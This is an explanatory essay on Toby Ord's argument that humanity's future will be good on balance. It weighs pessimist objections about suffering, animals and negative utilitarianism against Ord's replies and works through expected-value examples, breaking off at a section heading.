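# Toby Ord on whether humanity's long-term future will be good

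## What is the objection, and why does Ord need an answer to it?

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher who works on risks to humanity's survival. He first worked on global health and poverty, and founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that safeguarding humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time. He writes as an optimist who sees room, beyond the present dangers, for millions of future generations, an end to disease, poverty and injustice, and flourishing greater than anyone today can imagine.

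Critics doubt the premise behind that hope. A future with many more people would hold more joy, but it could also hold more pain. If the pain outweighed the joy, saving humanity from extinction would make the world worse. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, treats the value of continued existence as an open question, given how much suffering there is on Earth. According to Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the case for giving weight to extinction risk depends, on its face, largely on the answer to that question.

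### Ord's terms

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and an existential risk as the risk of one. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. Besides extinction, Ord counts a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could never recover, and a dystopia with no way out, which *The Precipice* describes as civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

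Existential risks include dystopia, so reducing them involves more than keeping humanity alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that people who don't think extinction would be very bad are still likely to consider a permanent totalitarian takeover a catastrophe. The objection therefore threatens the case for preventing extinction much more than the case for preventing tyranny.

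Ord uses "humanity" broadly, to include successors, even digital ones, that could achieve what humanity could. He also does not think that only humans count. In the book's second chapter, he explains that he focuses on humans because, as far as anyone knows, only they can judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgment. He counts the effects of their actions on animals as part of the value of what they do.

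In that chapter, "potential" covers all the futures that remain open to humanity, including those that depend on inventions nobody has made yet. Maheshwari points out in her review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, that these futures include ages of war, genocide and mass suffering, so it is odd to treat the loss of all of them together as bad. She suggests that Ord could count only the good futures, or say that extinction is bad because it means losing one kind of future, in which humanity fulfils its positive potential. Either change brings the word close to what Ord meant by it in the Future of Life Institute interview, the value of the best worlds that humanity could realistically bring about.

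Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It therefore depends on the whole range of outcomes, unlike potential, which depends only on the top of that range.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger thesis that far-future effects matter most in determining how good our options are. Neither view includes a forecast of whether the future will be good. A longtermist who expects a terrible future has as much reason as Ord to care about extinction, but may draw the opposite conclusion about whether to prevent it.

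### The argument and its reversal

Ord studied under Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the thought experiment behind much of this debate. According to a review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books, Parfit compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

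Deaths alone cannot explain that judgement. Both wars kill billions, and the total war adds only the last one per cent. Ord, who retells the case in his second chapter, locates the difference in what comes afterwards. Survivors of the 99 per cent war go through centuries of darkness and then rebuild, whereas the total war takes away every later generation as well. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

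1. If humanity avoids extinction, then in expectation nearly all human lives are still to come.
2. In expectation, that long future holds more good than bad.
3. Losing so much net good is a very great loss, even if nobody remains to feel it.
4. So extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involves.

The objection targets only step 2. This is awkward for Ord because the size of the future, which made his reason strong, now counts against it. If an average century is slightly bad on balance, a million such centuries are very bad. In Parfit's comparison, the total war would still kill tens of millions more people than the 99 per cent war, but it would also prevent a much larger amount of suffering.

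People can reject step 3 instead, and Ord once came close to doing so. The New York Review of Books quotes him admitting that as a younger man he "sometimes took comfort" in the idea that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, because nobody would be left to suffer or grieve. He came to see this as a version of Epicurus's argument that death is not bad for the person who dies, because that person is not there to experience it. Ord now replies that if he stepped into traffic and died, his life would go worse because it would contain less of what makes a life good, even though it would contain nothing more that was bad. This reply does not answer the separate objection that humanity's future will be miserable.

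This is a fair answer to Epicurus, but it works only if the years lost to the traffic would have been good. For someone who faced nothing but decades of agony, the same reasoning would make an early death a mercy. So Ord's defence of step 3 assumes step 2, which the pessimist has no reason to accept.

### Two kinds of pessimism

People can conclude that the future will be bad on balance for two separate reasons. One is empirical pessimism, the prediction that the future will contain more suffering than happiness when the two are weighed equally. Empirical pessimists often cite animal suffering as evidence. Mogensen cites Todd May, who argues that humans torment animals so much, and are so unlikely to stop, that human extinction might be morally desirable. Mogensen adds that this record may be a bad sign for how people would treat digital minds if they came to see them mainly as tools.

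The other route is evaluative. The critic may accept Ord's forecast of how much happiness and suffering lies ahead, but holds that suffering counts for more. The most extreme position is negative utilitarianism, which directs people to minimise suffering and gives happiness no weight of its own. Milder positions give happiness some weight, but less than suffering. Greaves similarly separates two reasons to doubt that extinction would be bad: a strong priority for reducing suffering, and the harm humans do to other species, which can raise this doubt even for someone who simply adds up welfare.

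The distinction matters because Ord needs a different reply to each. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. An empirical pessimist who came to accept those figures would have to concede, since the balance is +80. A critic who counts each unit of suffering six times would accept the same figures but arrive at 100 − 120, or −20. Evidence of progress in health or wealth would not change that verdict unless it showed suffering falling a good deal further. If the forecast were instead 20 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, philosophical arguments for weighing the two equally would not help Ord, because even with equal weights the total would be −80.

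### Why high potential does not settle the matter

A worked example makes the gap between potential and expected value easier to see. Let extinction have a value of zero. Suppose that survival leads to a very good future, worth +10, with a probability of 60 per cent; to a future worth nothing either way, with a probability of 30 per cent; and to a terrible future, worth −L, with a probability of 10 per cent. The expected value of survival is then

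(0.6 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) − (0.1 × L) = 6 − 0.1L

which falls below zero once L exceeds 60.

| Badness of the terrible future (L) | Potential (best outcome) | Expected value of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | +4 |
| 60 | +10 | 0 |
| 100 | +10 | −4 |

The middle column is the same in every row, and a good future is always the most likely outcome, six times as likely as the terrible one. The last row is still negative. To get that result, the pessimist has to assume that the terrible future is more than six times as bad as the good one is good. Whether anything could be that bad depends partly on the facts and partly on how to weigh suffering.

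Both kinds of pessimism fit into the formula. With L at 30, survival has an expected value of +3. An empirical pessimist might raise the probability of the terrible future to 25 per cent and lower that of the good one to 45 per cent, which brings the total to 4.5 − 7.5, or −3. A critic who weighs suffering more heavily might reach the same total by leaving the probabilities alone and trebling L to 90.

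Ord describes his subject as "potential, not prophecy". Mogensen quotes this phrase and comments that pessimists might agree about the potential while predicting that humanity will squander it. Ord's colleague William MacAskill (2025) makes a related point without the pessimism. He argues in *Better Futures* that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a surviving humanity could still fall far short of what is possible. But a future that falls short could still be good overall, so MacAskill's point is not enough to support the objection to Ord.

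Greaves examines several ways to define "potential" that might close the gap, two of which Ord considers in an endnote. One definition is the value of the best future that remains possible, but this misses obvious catastrophes. She imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible after the takeover, so potential by this definition has hardly dropped, although nearly all hope is gone. Another definition is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves rejects this too, because it excludes the cases in which people behave badly. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

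If she is right, Ord must show that the expected value is large and positive before he can say the same of potential. If he keeps to the best-future meaning, he can call potential large straight away, but the expected value could still be negative. In his second chapter, he urges readers who think it is negative to protect humanity anyway until people know more about whether its future is worth having. That advice postpones the judgment without giving any reason to expect a favourable one.

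### How much Ord rests on a good future

Ord has acknowledged that his argument depends on step 2. He told the Future of Life Institute that his account of human progress and his warnings of disaster belong together, though some people hear a contradiction, because the promise of the future is what makes its loss so grave. If all the trends pointed towards "a very dreary thing that had hardly any value in it", he said, he would not be that concerned about existential risk. That nearly worthless future corresponds to the zero in the example above. A future worth less than nothing would presumably be a bigger problem for his position.

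Parfit returned to the question late in life and did not sound certain. In *On What Matters* (2011), he was "inclined to believe" that the past had been worth it in hedonistic terms, meaning that it had held more happiness than suffering. He was more tentative about the future. Near the end of the work, he spent a few pages on whether all of history will prove worthwhile, a discussion Mogensen calls brief and inconclusive. Parfit leaned towards yes because our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will".

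Mogensen also separates the question of whether history as a whole has been worth it from the question of whether humanity should continue. Only the second bears on extinction. Past suffering has happened whether or not humanity survives, so it can count against survival only as evidence of what is to come.

### Ord's other reasons

Besides the value of the future, Ord offers four other reasons for preventing existential catastrophe, so that readers with different moral outlooks can each find one to accept. Doubt about whether the future will be good weakens some of these reasons more than others.

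The objection does least to weaken Ord's appeal to the harm that extinction would do to people now alive. A catastrophe that killed everyone this century would cause billions of early deaths, many of them agonising, however good or bad later centuries would have been. Yet this reason is narrower than Ord's main one. It would not apply if everyone freely chose to have no children, a case Ord raises, and it makes the war that kills everyone in Parfit's comparison only about one per cent worse than the war that kills 99 per cent. A pessimist can also fully accept this reason and still think that a vast and terrible future outweighs it.

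Duties to the past are harder to assess. Ord borrows Edmund Burke's picture of society as a partnership between generations, in which each receives an inheritance and hands it on. He adds that humanity can make amends for its past wrongs, such as genocide and the ruin of ecosystems, only if it survives. Neither the duty to make amends nor the wish to preserve existing languages, traditions and works of art requires the future to be good overall. But handing on an inheritance is a kindness only if it leaves the heirs better off, which the pessimist denies.

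Ord also appeals to what he calls civilisational virtue. He compares humanity to an impatient, imprudent adolescent who risks a whole life for the sake of an afternoon. The charge of imprudence rests mainly on the future being worth having. Even if the future would be bad, though, it would still be somewhat reckless to stumble into extinction without having thought about it.

Cosmic significance is the most vulnerable of the four to this objection. Humans may be the only beings in the universe capable of moral choice, in which case their extinction would remove the only chance of steering any of it towards what is good. But they might then also be the only species able to spread cruelty beyond Earth, as well as justice, so their uniqueness raises the stakes in both directions. The remaining argument is that something so rare has value whatever it does, which a critic concerned with suffering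 will probably not accept.

Ord ends the survey in his second chapter by saying that he is most confident in the reasons based on the value of humanity's present and of its future. If that future were not good, he would still have the reason based on the present. That is enough to justify a great deal of work against pandemics and nuclear war, but by itself it would make a war that kills everyone barely worse than one that kills 99 per cent.

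## Why does Ord expect the future to be better than the past?

Ord's optimism starts from history. In the first chapter of *The Precipice*, he argues that people now live substantially better, on average, than at any earlier time, and that if humanity avoids catastrophe, it can "cautiously expect this progress to continue". Assuming survival is right here because the dispute is over how good the future would be if humanity survives.

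### Two centuries of gains

According to Ord, growing wealth did little for the ordinary person for thousands of years. Whenever people learned to produce more, the population grew to match, and income per head stayed near subsistence. This changed with the Industrial Revolution, when total income began to grow faster than population. Ord reports gains of similar size in education and health.

| | Before the Industrial Revolution | Ord's figure in 2020 |
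|---|---|---|
| People living on less than two dollars a day | 19 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| People able to read and write | 1 in 10 | more than 8 in 10 |
| Life expectancy | 20 to 30 years | 72 years |

The poverty figures are adjusted for inflation and purchasing power. Health improved everywhere. In 1800 Iceland had the world's highest life expectancy, at 43 years, and by 2020 every country had passed 50.

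Ord concludes that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists, who have to explain why progress should fail now after lasting so long. He quotes Thomas Macaulay, who complained in 1830 that people in every earlier age had also believed their society's best days were over. Over the next 190 years, lifespans doubled and eight in ten people escaped extreme poverty.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that decline is about to begin. It is a much weaker basis for a forecast over the very long run. Two hundred years is a thousandth of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, as Ord notes, and a five-millionth of the billion years for which he thinks Earth may stay habitable. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how far such a short run can carry a prediction. The rule starts from ignorance about how often something succeeds. After *n* successes in a row, it puts the chance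 that the next *m* attempts all succeed at

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If each of the past two centuries counts as a success, then n = 2 and the chance that the next century also brings improvement is 3/4, which favours Macaulay. The chance that all of the next 10,000 centuries bring improvement is 3/10,003, or about 0.03 per cent.

Ord needs life only to reach a good level and mostly stay there, not to improve for ten thousand centuries in a row. He can also point out that each generation inherits the innovations of all the earlier ones, a cause of improvement that the formula leaves out. But his own history includes a long exception. He writes that in the centuries after the Agricultural Revolution, people generally worked more, ate worse and suffered more disease. Farming made humanity far more powerful, but for a long time it made the average person's life worse.

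"Better" does not mean "good", since every indicator in the table could look just as it does if average welfare had risen from −50 to −10. Material measures have also risen much more clearly than happiness has, as Jacy Reese Anthis observes in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022). Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies which beings people come to care about. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, reported happiness has barely moved since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. This does not cancel the gains in the table, since few people would swap places with a peasant of 1700, and the survey begins after most of the gains in rich countries had happened. But it suggests that further growth may add less than earlier growth did.

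The share of people in extreme poverty fell from 19 in 20 in 1800 to one in ten in 2020, but the number fell only modestly, from roughly 950 million of about a billion people to between 700 and 800 million. Most of the improvement consists of billions of additional people who are not poor. This is still excellent news for Ord, because he can count those extra lives as a gain, but a critic who cares mainly about the amount of misery will be less impressed.

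### How good life could become

Ord's next reason rests on what humanity could achieve rather than on any trend. Malaria, depression, dementia, torture and oppression still spoil the present, but he thinks humanity can end them with enough time. He calls a world without agony and injustice "just a lower bound on how good life could be", and points to life's best moments of joy, beauty and love as a hint of how much better it could get. If human minds can already experience moments so much better than ordinary life, and science has found no upper limit, then descendants with ages to explore might learn to live that well all the time, or even better. They might also discover kinds of value that nobody has yet imagined.

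The peaks might not last. Anthis lists what he calls treadmills among his reasons for pessimism, since even people with great material resources can be very unhappy. But he adds that this problem may be solvable, because people might learn to tune their minds for greater happiness.

A more serious difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to suffering. Life's worst moments are also brief for most people and suggest extremes far outside ordinary experience, and science has found no limit to how bad suffering can get. Anthis adds that when people imagine the greatest possible happiness and the greatest possible suffering, the suffering tends to seem larger. The reasoning therefore widens the range of possible futures at both ends. For it to support optimism, Ord must also assume that people will steer towards the joy and away from the agony.

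People generally want good things for themselves, and as technology improves they get more of what they want. Ord relied on a version of this premise in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. He said that nobody has to build a shockingly alien world, because if people think such a world would be worse, they shouldn't create it. He described a more familiar world, with better art, happier lives, richer friendships and fewer untimely deaths, and called it a lower bound on what humanity could achieve.

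Ord uses "lower bound" to mean that humanity could do at least this well if it chose to, not that it is guaranteed to. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that people might hesitate to dwell on good scenarios when things could get so bad. Ord allowed that this could be right, and said he was trying to show the shape of humanity's potential, not necessarily the most likely future. Her colleague Robert Wiblin then said that a surviving humanity seemed to him much more likely than not to settle for something far short of the best, and Ord granted that this could be right too.

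So the argument from peak experiences makes the best future better but no more likely. It can still raise the expected value substantially if the chance of reaching such a future is not tiny and the worst futures are not as bad as the best ones are good. Ord needs other grounds for thinking that people will choose well, and the obvious place to look is their moral record.

### From moral argument to conduct

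*The Precipice* describes a gradual widening of the moral community, as people came to recognise the rights of women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities. In the sixty years before Ord wrote, people extended their moral concern to the environment and the welfare of animals. Ord says that reformers and activists fought for these changes, which did not simply follow from prosperity. In the second chapter, he lists the abolition of slavery, the environmental movement and the animal rights movement as cases in which citizens took up the cause of others and held leaders to account.

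In the interview, Koehler asked why anyone should expect existential risk to fall, given that it had so far risen with humanity's power. Ord answered that the moral arguments for protecting the future are strong and that few people have heard them yet. He said that animal welfare and environmentalism hardly figured in common-sense morality before the twentieth century, yet many people now judge one another by whether they eat meat or recycle.

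Koehler replied that his examples made her more worried. She said the arguments against factory farming were clear and more people accepted them, but the problem kept growing because strong incentives stood in the way. Ord pointed to Britain, which had raised its standards for farmed animals and nearly stopped burning coal, and said such harms were often falling relative to economic output. Wiblin called the picture mixed, since more animals were suffering in factory farms every year but meat substitutes were getting better. Ord guessed that the proportion of vegetarians had been rising, but Koehler said it had been "oddly flat".

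Ord then weakened his claim. He said his examples got him "halfway to the argument" because they show that a cause can become part of ordinary morality within a generation. He accepted that Koehler was right to also ask whether the moral view then wins and determines what people do.

The second challenge matters more for the value of the future, because a shift in opinion does not help a chicken whose cage stays the same. Ord's point about economic output does not help much either, since what matters is the total harm to animals, not the harm per unit of output. If harm per unit halves while output triples, total harm rises by half.

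There is also reason to doubt that the successes for humans will carry over to animals. Women, workers and colonised peoples could organise, strike, vote or rebel, and enslaved people could revolt or escape. Animals can do none of this on their own behalf. Other people also often had selfish reasons to give way to these groups. Anthis mentions, for example, that extending human rights could enlarge the supply of labour. Two centuries of moral progress may therefore show mainly that people with some power can win protection, which would be a poor guide to how beings with none will be treated.

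Ord can answer that meat substitutes might make factory farms obsolete whatever people's motives. Even Anthis thinks that technology will arguably end factory farming. But if farms close because something cheaper replaces them, that would be weak evidence of how people would treat the next group of powerless creatures whose suffering was useful to them. Ord himself warns in the book's introduction that humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", which is hard to reconcile with much confidence in its moral growth.

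### Animals on farms

Ord thinks that animals matter in themselves, so his assessment of whether the future will be better than the past has to include them. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book, Ord (2020) counts the meat industry's treatment of billions of animals among the injustices that must end, and adds that people can end them if humanity survives.

Counting farmed animals can change whether the world has improved overall, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an early world contains 1 billion people with an average welfare of +2 and 1 billion farmed animals with an average of −1, for a total of +1 billion. In a later world, 8 billion people average +5 and 50 billion farmed animals still average −1. If we count only humans, welfare has risen twentyfold, from +2 billion to +40 billion. If we also count the animals, total welfare has fallen from +1 billion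 to −10 billion.

The result depends heavily on how bad an animal's life is and how much it counts. At −0.5 per animal, the later world would total +15 billion. Nobody knows the right figure, so these sums cannot show that the present is bad overall, only that the table of human gains cannot settle the question for anyone who shares Ord's view of animals.

Todd May's case for human extinction, which Mogensen cites, rests on how humans treat animals and on the premise that they are unlikely to stop. That premise does most of the work. In a future lasting a million years, another century or two of factory farming would hardly affect the total if it then ended for good. Let *p* be the probability that it does end, and leave wild animals aside for now. With the numbers above, each later year is worth +40 billion without farming and −10 billion with it, so survival has a positive expected value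 when

40p − 10(1 − p) > 0

which holds for any *p* above 20 per cent. May would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the cruelty will go on. But if each farmed animal's life is worth −2 instead of −1, the yearly loss becomes 60 billion and *p* has to exceed 60 per cent. Ord and May could agree on every fact about today's farms and still reach opposite conclusions, either because they disagree about what people will do or because they weigh a hen's suffering differently.

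On the first of these, the evidence doesn't strongly favour either Ord or May. Growing numbers of farmed animals and flat rates of vegetarianism support May's view in the short run. But factory farming is a recent practice that depends on particular technologies, and a forecast that it will last a million years needs more support than a few decades of growth. The objection to Ord's reading of the human record applies equally to May's reading of the animal record.

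### Animals in the wild

May's argument also leaves open what would happen after humans were gone. Farmed animals would mostly disappear with the farms, but wild animals would live on. The earlier example set the value of extinction at zero, which simplifies the calculation but leaves out everything that would still be alive.

How much this matters depends on what wild animals' lives are like. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which, as Anthis points out, often conflicts with the individual's welfare. Many fish, frogs and insects produce hundreds or thousands of young. In a stable population, only about two from each pair live to breed, and nearly all the rest die early from hunger, disease or predators. If those young can suffer, nature may contain far more misery than enjoyment. That is very uncertain, because nobody knows which of these creatures feel anything. Anthis also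 notes that people may overestimate how much suffering counts when they look at nature.

Ord gives humans a special place partly because they are the only known moral agents. If Earth is the only place with life, he writes in his second chapter, they may also be the only creatures able to look after that life, protect it from natural disasters and one day help it flourish across the universe. He told the Future of Life Institute that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life in roughly 500 million to a billion years. People could delay this by shading the planet, blocking about 1 per cent of sunlight at first and a further 1 per cent about every billion years. Life might then last for about 7 billion more years.

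If wild animals' lives are good on the whole, this stewardship is a strong reason to want humanity to survive. If their lives are bad, it would prolong their suffering at least sevenfold, and carrying the biosphere to other planets, a possibility Wiblin discussed with Ord, would multiply that suffering again. Ord calls the harms done to animals "in the natural world" an injustice, but he appears to mean the harm industry has caused there, not the hunger, parasites and predation that existed long before industry.

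The uncomfortable possibility about nature is also a problem for people who welcome human extinction. If humans die out, wild animals will go on suffering for as long as the planet can support them, with no one left to help. If humans survive and leave nature alone, the animals will suffer just as much, so their suffering doesn't affect the comparison. If humans survive and learn to relieve that suffering, their survival brings a benefit that nothing else could provide. Anthis adds that another species might evolve in humanity's absence and build a similar society, perhaps with farms of its own.

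Because wild animals suffer, the value of humanity's survival depends on whether people will use their growing power to spare animals pain or to spread life as it is, so this suffering does not simply favour extinction. Ord's claim that only humans can act for moral reasons is plausible, but it shows only that they could help. People have so far made little attempt to reduce the suffering that nature causes, and many who love wild places would oppose doing so.

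### Adding up the arguments

Anthis tries to weigh all of this. He lists six arguments for expecting human expansion into space to be good, six for expecting it to be bad, and eleven that could count either way. The favourable ones include historical progress, people's tendency to want good things, and the benefits of cooperation. The unfavourable ones include humanity's treatment of people and animals so far, the wish for power or revenge, and the use of suffering as a threat. Some facts appear on both sides. For example, factory farming might show that the worst harms happen by accident, because people want cheap meat rather than pain, or that people choose such harms, since they could stop and do not.

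Anthis gives each argument a score for how strongly it counts and combines the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total is highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often the different methods give each result, not how likely a good or bad future is. Anthis concludes that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive", which is a weaker claim than that it is negative. He therefore prefers work on improving the quality of future lives to work on increasing their number.

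Anthis admits that his scores are subjective, and many of the arguments overlap, so someone using the list could easily count the same evidence twice. The list is mainly useful against Ord for checking what his case leaves out. Ord's best evidence, the rise in human living standards, falls under only one of the twenty-three headings. Others who share Ord's concern for the far future have been tentative too. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom Anthis quotes, wrote in 2013 that he tended to think the future's expected value was positive, partly because human well-being had risen for centuries. But he called it an open question and asked for stronger arguments on either side.

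Anthis gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness throughout. He acknowledges that the belief that preventing suffering always comes first would arguably outweigh everything else on the list for anyone who holds it.

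## Can future happiness make up for the worst suffering?

Even if all of Ord's forecasts came true and life stayed good for a million years, some people would still suffer torture, or pain that no drug relieves. A critic who thinks no amount of happiness in other people's lives can make up for that suffering would call the future bad overall.

Ord had answered such critics seven years before *The Precipice*, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). He wrote the essay for friends in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Ord is sympathetic to utilitarianism, so he attacks only the priority that negative utilitarians give to suffering. He distinguishes four versions of their view. Two have "lexical" in their names, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

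| Version | How suffering and happiness compare | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | Its supporters would not mind a utopia losing nearly all its joy |
| Lexical | Both count, but no happiness outweighs any suffering, however slight | Its supporters would give up a utopia to prevent one pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | Both count, but there is an amount of suffering that no happiness outweighs | It requires a sudden jump in value |
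| Weak | Both count, but suffering counts for more | It lacks a clear common scale |

Ord calls it perfectly reasonable to weigh happiness and suffering equally but concentrate on relieving suffering because that usually does more good.

### Complaints about scholarship

The essay drew long replies from the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) and from Magnus Vinding, who wrote the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022). Ord wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson names several who held it or something close to it, including Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and Thomas Metzinger. Vinding adds that Ord misreads Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired the modern debate. Ord took Popper to be offering a rule of thumb for public policy, but Popper called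 the fight against suffering a duty. Both replies also object to loaded wording, such as Ord's remark that one would have to be "crazy" to accept what the absolute version implies.

These complaints are mostly fair, and Ord was wrong about the lack of support. But none of his arguments depends on how many philosophers agree with him.

### Utopia and the pinprick

Ord tests the absolute version by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its people with only the mild pleasures of listening to muzak and eating potatoes. Someone who counts only suffering has no reason to prevent this. He tests the lexical version by adding one person who pricks a thumb on a rose and thinks the scent was worth it. A supporter of this version would have to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent that prick.

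The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that words like "threat" and "losing" appeal to status quo bias, people's attachment to whatever already exists. If no world existed yet, and someone had to choose between creating a blissful one and creating one whose people are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing, it would be less obvious that choosing the untroubled world is wrong.

The new framing removes some of the horror, but anyone who values joy for its own sake still has a reason to create the blissful world. Only those who think, like Epicurus and some Buddhists, that life gets no better than an untroubled mind will have no reason to prefer either world. Ord's case against the two extreme versions therefore holds for most people. His optimism is still open to challenge, because a critic need only claim that happiness can't make up for suffering beyond some threshold.

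### From a pinprick to agony

Ord argues against the threshold by lining up levels of pain from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely many times as bad as the one below, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. For example, if there were a hundred steps and each doubled the badness, agony would be 2^100 (about 10^30) times as bad. Supporters of a threshold agree that some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a vastly larger amount should outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, they must hold that a tiny increase in pain can make things infinitely worse, that adding one pinprick can do so, or that the value of happiness has a limit.

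Knutsson answers that the boundary may be vague, just as no single hair marks the difference between men who are clearly bald and men who clearly aren't. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Ord assumes ordinary numbers can represent value and can simply be added up, which believers in a threshold deny.

Ord's argument works without numbers, so the objection about them is weaker than it looks. At each step, the question is whether enough people in slightly milder pain would be worse than one person in slightly stronger pain. If the answer is always yes, then enough pinpricks are worse than one person's agony. And if some happiness can make up for each pinprick, enough happiness can make up for them all, and so for the agony. Defenders of a threshold must answer no at some step. Because the threshold may be vague, they don't have to say which step, but they still have to believe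 that there is one where even a billion people in slightly milder pain would not be as bad as one person in slightly stronger pain. That is strange but not contradictory, and Ord says he can imagine someone accepting it if they had to.

Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness might have an upper limit. If all the happiness there could ever be is worth at most 1 million units, it can make up for suffering worth −500,000 but never for suffering worth −2 million. This avoids the jump, but it means that near the limit, further happy lives would add almost nothing, even in a world where nobody suffered.

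### The trade-offs people accept

Ord calls the weak version incoherent because suffering and happiness have no natural unit in common. If both are measured by moral importance, a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness by definition. He concludes that supporters must measure both by how much they contribute to a person's well-being. This leads to his main argument, which he directs at all four versions.

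People often accept discomfort in order to enjoy something. They go to the gym, work hard to afford nicer food, and stay to the end of a film even when they are very hungry. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness gets a total of 10 − 50 = −40, and so must forbid a trade that is better for everyone.

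Knutsson doubts that these examples exchange suffering for happiness. Exercise may not involve suffering, and it prevents illness later. Staying to the end of the film avoids the frustration of leaving early. He offers a clearer case, in which someone lets a medical company make them ill for a day and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. It seems reasonable to him to call that trade unwise. He also points out that the extra weight given to suffering can apply to well-being itself. If suffering harms a person more than equally intense happiness benefits them, then a trade that is morally bad because of that weight is also bad for the person.

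Both replies add that people who weigh suffering and happiness equally also need a common scale. This largely defeats the charge of incoherence, because any scale of felt intensity that allows the claim "equally important" also allows "twice as important".

Ord's main argument holds against anyone who accepts his measure of well-being and then adds a moral penalty for suffering. Against Knutsson's version, it depends on how much pain people think joy is worth. People's choices suggest that joy is often worth moderate pain, but they reveal little about torture, because hardly anyone has ever chosen to be tortured for a reward.

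In all of Ord's examples, the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. Across a long future the two would often be different people, and a torture victim gains nothing from a stranger's happiness centuries later. In a passage Ord quotes, Popper objected especially to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure", and someone can accept every trade-off in the essay and still agree with him.

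### Mogensen's five premises

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, takes up this question of trade-offs between different people. He shows that five principles, each plausible on its own, together imply a lexical threshold. There is a life so tortured that adding even one such life makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. The principles are:

1. **Completeness.** For any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
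2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Separability.** People who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.
4. **Torture is worse than any amount of mild misery.** Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
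5. **Enough bad lives outweigh any good ones.** Adding excellent lives makes things worse overall if enough lives that are not worth living come with them, even if those are only slightly bad.

The proof first strengthens the fourth premise. If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones, then by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and ten billion no worse than ten trillion. That contradicts the fourth premise, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the fifth premise, adding enough slightly bad lives to any number of excellent ones makes the combination worse than nothing. Replacing all those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still.

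Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, but examines what we would have to give up to avoid it. He cannot take giving up transitivity seriously. If we give up separability, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians could affect whether people today should have children. Completeness is easier to give up, but the remaining premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion and the future holds an expected 10^28 people, an estimate Mogensen cites, then a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of torture for each person would be enough to reach that number in expectation.

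A defender of Ord can therefore deny only the fourth or fifth premise. Denying the fifth means holding that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory that allows this by giving each life two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The deep score takes priority. If an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a slightly bad one (0, −1), then one excellent life and *n* slightly bad lives total (1, −*n*), which is better than (0, 0) however large *n* is. This would also help Ord with animals, since short lives that were only slightly bad could never outweigh the best human ones.

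But that theory contains the kind of discontinuity that Ord's essay rejects, so he would be more consistent if he denied the fourth premise. If agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick, enough mild misery is worse than ten billion lives of constant agony. Many people find this very hard to believe, though Mogensen notes that some specialists don't find it repugnant.

Even someone who accepts all five premises need not favour extinction. Mogensen points out that perhaps nobody will ever suffer badly enough to reach the threshold. His conclusion also ranks outcomes but doesn't establish what anyone should do, and there may be other reasons to preserve humanity.

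### An hour of torture

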